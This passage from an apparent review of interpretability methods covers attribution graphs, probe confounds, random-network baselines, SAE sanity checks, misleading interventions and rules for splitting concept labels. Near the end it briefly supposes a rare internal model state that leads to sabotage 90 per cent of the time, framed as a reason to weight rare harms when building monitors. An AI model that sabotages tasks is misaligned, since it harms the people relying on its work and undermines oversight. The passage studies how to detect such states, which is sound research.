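Ablating the probe-only features changed the score but usually not the next token, while ablating the output-only features did the reverse. The researchers conclude that encoding a concept and producing output use separate circuits. They found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, except that ablating the probe-only features for truthfulness had almost no effect. The truthfulness probe at that layer was only 55 per cent accurate, so there was little for its graph to explain.

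The probe and output graphs are only partly separate. Across the four concepts, 46 to 60 per cent of the features in the probe graphs also appeared in the output graphs. For toxicity, the probe graph shared about 166 features with the output graph and had about 190 of its own. Ablating the shared features affected both the score and the next token, most strongly for truthfulness, where the score fell by 93 per cent and the token changed on two-thirds of prompts.

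The sorting also makes the clean contrast more likely, because the researchers chose the probe-only features for contributing to the score and not appearing in the graph for the next token. The ablations confirm that the graphs predict real effects, but they don't show that the network is organised into two systems. A change in the next token also doesn't measure whether the network expresses the concept. After an abusive quotation, the next token may be neutral both before and after the ablation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether recognising toxicity and writing toxic text use different circuits.

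Even so, the graphs can show what a probe's label covers. Two first-layer features accounted for much of the toxicity score, and each was present in about half of the prompts. One responded to insults about someone's intelligence and the other to swear words and slurs, so a high score can have at least two causes, which a company might want to treat differently. The most informative feature for sentiment was present in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect film reviews in general. One feature for truthfulness responded to place names, probably because many of the false statements put cities in the wrong country.

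These examples suggest where to look for a split, but a different graph alone doesn't justify a different label. Graphs for the same concept varied from prompt to prompt while sharing a core. The features that best predicted the score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Giving every distinct graph its own label would produce almost one label per prompt. Any method that groups inputs by cause has the same problem, so a researcher who finds two routes to a state still needs to check whether the difference affects what the network does next.

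The graphs also inherit errors from the transcoder and probe used to build them. If the transcoder merges two properties in one feature, the graph can't separate them, and if the probe's score mixes truth with place names, the graph explains that mixed score. Palit and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single GPU, and the largest part took about 26 hours, but they used transcoders that other researchers had already trained.

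### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends partly on what the researcher already has. Distributed alignment search needs a candidate algorithm, and Concept-Targeted Attribution needs a probe and a transcoder. Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis and PURE need only a unit to examine and inputs that activate it.

| Method | Evidence it uses | What it can separate | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
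| Automaton extraction (Weiss and colleagues) | Verdicts on strings with the same continuation | States of a recurrent network that lead to different later verdicts | Seconds for simple languages, impractical for complicated ones | Stops too early or produces a huge automaton |
| Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (Hoang and colleagues) | Changes in next-token scores after ablation | Contexts in which one feature has different effects | Runs with and without the feature in up to 64 contexts | Finds no neat grouping for most features |
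| PURE (Dreyer and colleagues) | Contributions from the layer below | Inputs that activate one neuron by different routes | A partial backward pass for each input | Returns the requested number of clusters even if the neuron has one role |
| Distributed alignment search | Answers after swapping part of a state | States with different values of a proposed variable | Training for each candidate and layer | Needs a good candidate, and partial success is hard to interpret |
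| Combined causal models (Pîslar and colleagues) | Success of swaps between pairs of inputs | Inputs on which different algorithms fit | Two swaps for every pair of inputs and every candidate | Forms and scores groups with the same swaps |
| Concept-Targeted Attribution (Palit and colleagues) | Features' contributions to a probe's score | Different sources of the same score | A trained transcoder and a graph for each prompt | Inherits merging from the transcoder and the probe |

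## Differences that do not matter and tests that mislead

Different prompts almost always produce different internal states, so a researcher who looks for differences will almost always find some. Splitting a label wherever the states differ leaves less data for each new label and can suggest mechanisms that the network doesn't have. Tests of which differences matter can also mislead if they lack a proper comparison or if the intervention itself changes how the network works.

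### Three kinds of reasoning or three data sets

Logicians distinguish deduction (applying a rule), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents these as separate modes. They took 250 problems of each type, each type from a different benchmark (LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction), and trained a probe at each layer on the state at the last token of the prompt.

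At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the mode with 100 per cent balanced accuracy on problems held out from its training. The states formed three clusters with almost no overlap, and a test with shuffled labels ruled out chance. Researchers often treat such results as evidence that a network has a separate representation for each kind of reasoning. But the mode always matched the benchmark, so Sahoo and colleagues ran four checks:

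| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict the benchmark instead of the mode | 100% |
| Predict the mode from the number of answer options alone | 33.3% |
| Compare only the two benchmarks with four options | Nearly 100% |
| Predict the mode after removing benchmark, number of options and reply length from the states | About 33.5% |

The first result had to match the original, because the two sets of labels are identical. The second is hard to interpret because the researchers say the number of options partly separates the modes, but 33.3 per cent is what guessing would give. Since only the abductive problems have two options, a simple rule based on that number could get two-thirds right. The third result shows that the probe doesn't need the number of options, since vocabulary and subject matter also differ between benchmarks.

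Sahoo and colleagues conclude from the fourth check that format explains the whole separation, but that check would have given much the same result if the network did have three reasoning modes. They used regression to predict each state from the format variables, then subtracted the prediction. Since the benchmark is one of those variables, the prediction is roughly the average state m for that benchmark, which leaves

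r = h − m

All three groups now average about zero, so a linear probe has almost nothing left to separate, whatever caused the original difference. The researchers acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal. They leave it to future work to remove only the effects of the number of options and the reply length.

The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence for reasoning modes, but the checks don't rule them out either. As with the bombs and cakes, the data is missing some combinations, such as deductive problems in the style of the other two benchmarks.

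The researchers also tested whether the differences affect behaviour. They steered the model from one mode towards another on up to 15 problems it had answered wrongly, and 40.0 per cent of the answers became correct. Steering along 20 random directions at the same strength corrected 31.7 per cent on average, and five of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction. This gives

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

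which is far from significant. Steering changed the apparent mode of reasoning about as often with random directions as with the chosen one. Adding two mode directions at once made every reply incoherent, but so did adding two random ones.

These controls provide no evidence that the directions control reasoning, but the experiment could have detected only a large effect. With 15 problems, the difference was six corrected answers against just under five. The model's written reasoning matched a description of the intended mode 42.5 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance. This measure relied on similarity to three short descriptions and could easily miss subtler differences. The evidence therefore does not support splitting "reasoning" into three labels. The evidence for three modes of sycophancy has the same weakness.

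### Plausible structure in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis but deliberately left out the correction for testing many places in the brain at once, and found places that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, and that researchers should run the same analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for.

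The paper's main example compares a trained network with 100 copies that have random weights. The p-value has the same form as before, with random networks in place of random directions. The paper applies the test to three probes:

| Property | Network | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Location of named places | Pythia 160M | Final layers most clearly |

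The probe predicted sentiment from every layer of the trained BERT much better than chance, the usual comparison, so the finding would have looked secure. But a random network also passes on information about which words are present, and words such as "wonderful" reveal sentiment. The test shows that the probe gives no good evidence that training added information about sentiment, not that BERT lacks such information.

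The right comparison depends on the claim. In the test on named places, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so the test measured only what the later layers contributed. A researcher can also randomise one block of layers, use a partly trained version of the network or shuffle the labels. Shuffling would not have exposed the problem with the reasoning modes, because it breaks the labels' link with the benchmark as well as with the mode.

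Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need similar checks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automated descriptions predicted where features were active about equally well for the trained and random models, though the gap was wider for small models. When each token was given a new random embedding every time it appeared, the predictions fell to near chance. The descriptions therefore seem to depend on each token affecting the model's activations in a consistent way, which doesn't require training.

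The features themselves differed in a way that a description score alone does not capture. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They fixed either the read sides or the write sides at random values, or let the write sides move only slightly from random starting points. The scores of these baselines came close to those of ordinary SAEs:

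| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one attribute without others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are only partly random, because training still adjusts the rest of the SAE. The version with slightly movable write sides requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still allows a unit vector to have a perpendicular component of length up to 0.6. Even so, the results show that a dictionary can score well when training cannot freely set its directions. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that the network itself makes the distinctions in the dictionary.

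### How an intervention can mislead

Interventions can test whether a distinction matters, but they may put the network in a state it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found this problem with three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing states with SAE reconstructions, and swapping parts of states found by distributed alignment search.

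Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both original states belong to it.

Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which such a state produces the expected answer by the wrong route. The network reads a state of four numbers and computes three units:

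u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

It answers A if their sum is above zero. There are two natural states for A and two for B. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and a researcher adds this vector to each B state to turn it into A:

| State | h | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
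| A2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

After the intervention, both B states lead to the answer A, but the altered B1 does so through u₃, which is inactive in every natural state. Someone who looked only at the answer would wrongly treat the altered B1 as an ordinary A and take the result as confirmation that the vector is what makes a state an A.

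The altered state can also behave differently from a natural A, but only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, which becomes more likely as a context value v rises. The altered B1 leads to A when v is below 0.75 and to C when it is higher. No natural state in the example leads to C until v exceeds 1.25. A test at low v would therefore miss the difference, while a test at v = 1 would suggest that A states differ, when the intervention itself created the difference.

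Some unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the result. A network may also respond only to the sign of some number, so changing its magnitude has no effect. Whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim being made about the network, because a shift that preserves the final answer may still change the intermediate steps.

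As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues penalise the distance from natural states while searching for the part of the state to swap. For each altered state ĥ, they find natural states with the values that the swap should have produced, and take their average h*. They then add a penalty to the search:

½|ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing the success of the swaps. In a synthetic task, searching with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the result worked better on classes left out of the search.

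The penalty reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and averaging can fail when a label merges states. In the small network, the average of A1 and A2 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a sum of zero and so doesn't lead to A. A1 and A2 reach the answer through different units, so pulling altered states towards their average would make the intervention fail.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

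Even when every intervention gives the predicted result, another explanation may fit just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could list its circuits (subsets of its neurons and connections) and check which still gave the right answers after everything else was deleted.

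One study examined a network that detects when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It found 85 perfect circuits, and there were on average about 536 consistent ways to label the neurons of each circuit with logic gates. The study also worked in reverse, starting from two algorithms for the task. One computes "either input but not both", and the other computes "the first without the second, or the second without the first". There were 159 ways to match the steps of these algorithms to the network's activations so that every interchange intervention gave the predicted answer, and they included matches for both algorithms.

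The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 when the hidden layers were two neurons wide to 910,000 when they were five neurons wide. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the trend was no longer significant beyond four gates.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the search again covered only a tiny network. Language models perform many tasks with the same neurons, which may allow fewer alternative circuits. The researchers reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

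More varied interventions can rule out some explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Deleting either neuron leaves the output unchanged, so A alone and B alone both seem to explain the network. But if A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A, which leaves the one with both neurons. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which tests will distinguish the explanations.

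The way researchers match an algorithm to a network can also make success too easy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm with any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs lead to different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
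- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Because each input has its own state, the map can in effect identify the inputs involved in a swap and output a state that produces the required result. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, so a perfect match gives no information about how the network does it. The second assumption is plausible for transformers, as the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests, but the third can fail in language models with large vocabularies.

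Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". They tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. A flexible non-linear map aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only when the model was fully trained, and its alignment roughly tracked the model's performance on the task.

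The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new data. On another task, even the flexible map did no better than about 50 per cent for one of the algorithms. In the experiment with names, it failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. The theorem therefore doesn't invalidate the linear maps that researchers normally use, such as those of Pîslar and colleagues, but it does show that successful swaps are weak evidence unless researchers limit the map's flexibility and test it on new kinds of input.

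### How fine should labels be?

Some researchers want labels to track causal roles that stay the same across contexts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a claim about a network should specify the quantity of interest, the interventions that define it and the alternatives that the evidence can't rule out. For example, they distinguish three claims about refusal: that a state predicts refusal, that changing the state makes refusal more common, and that changing it in a particular way would have caused refusal on a particular prompt. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported.

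A hidden distinction is like the difference between two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so a researcher without a magnet would have no reason to label them differently. Similarly, a label that has worked so far may still merge states that will behave differently in a new situation.

Others accept a coarse label if it works for a stated purpose. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability by success on test tasks that represent an ultimate goal. A company that only wants to flag harmful requests may not need to know whether its probe has found one mechanism or several. Requiring the company to identify the true mechanism could delay a useful tool, especially if different descriptions of the network fit equally well.

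Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to actual use only if the test rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail in use. They cite SAE probes that failed when the data changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the practical view of explanations but adds that a result that looks useful still needs a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty.

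The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can know where they will use a label. If a company can sample the requests its monitor will check, good performance on that sample is a strong argument for a coarse label. The argument is weaker for a lie detector that has to work on future models, or on lies nobody has observed yet. Even Joshi and colleagues think the level of detail needed depends on the task. They suggest that steering may need only a group of related directions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual variables.

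### When to stop splitting

Both views support a rule for when to stop: split a label only when the split improves predictions on held-out contexts or interventions. Suppose a label covers two groups of states, with shares π and 1 − π, that lead to a behaviour at rates r₁ and r₂. If the rates are known, splitting the label reduces the average squared error by

π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₂)²

Splitting also has a cost, because the researcher has to estimate two rates from the same n examples. This adds about σ²/n to the expected error, where σ² is the variance of the behaviour within the groups. A split therefore improves predictions on average only if

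π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₂)² > σ²/n

If two equally common groups have rates close to 0.5 that differ by 0.05, the gain from splitting them is 0.25 × 0.0025 = 0.000625. Since σ² is about 0.25, the split helps only with more than about 400 examples. With fewer, the merged label usually predicts better even though the groups differ.

The researcher should choose the split on one set of data and test it on another. If she tries 20 useless splits and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, she has a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one, assuming the tests are independent. Random splits of the same sizes and a repeat of the procedure on a network with random weights both provide baselines. She should also set in advance the smallest improvement that would affect her decision.

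The held-out contexts must differ in anything else that might explain the split. Qwen answered 73.2 per cent of the deductive problems correctly, compared with 93.6 per cent of the inductive and 91.2 per cent of the abductive ones. Splitting by mode would therefore improve predictions of its accuracy on new problems from the same three benchmarks, but splitting by benchmark would work equally well because each mode has its own benchmark. The label "deductive" would be justified only if it also improved predictions on deductive problems with the format and subject matter of the other benchmarks.

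When intervening on a network, the researcher should compare the altered states with natural ones and include random changes of the same size. The rule also helps with feature dictionaries, which have no natural final size, because a researcher can stop enlarging a dictionary when more features no longer improve the predictions she needs.

Average error is a poor guide when a rare state could do great harm. If one state in a thousand leads to sabotage 90 per cent of the time and the rest do so 10 per cent of the time, giving the rare state its own label reduces the average squared error by only about 0.0006. The researcher should then weight each mistake by the harm it could cause and look for contexts in which the rare state might appear, because a random sample may contain none.
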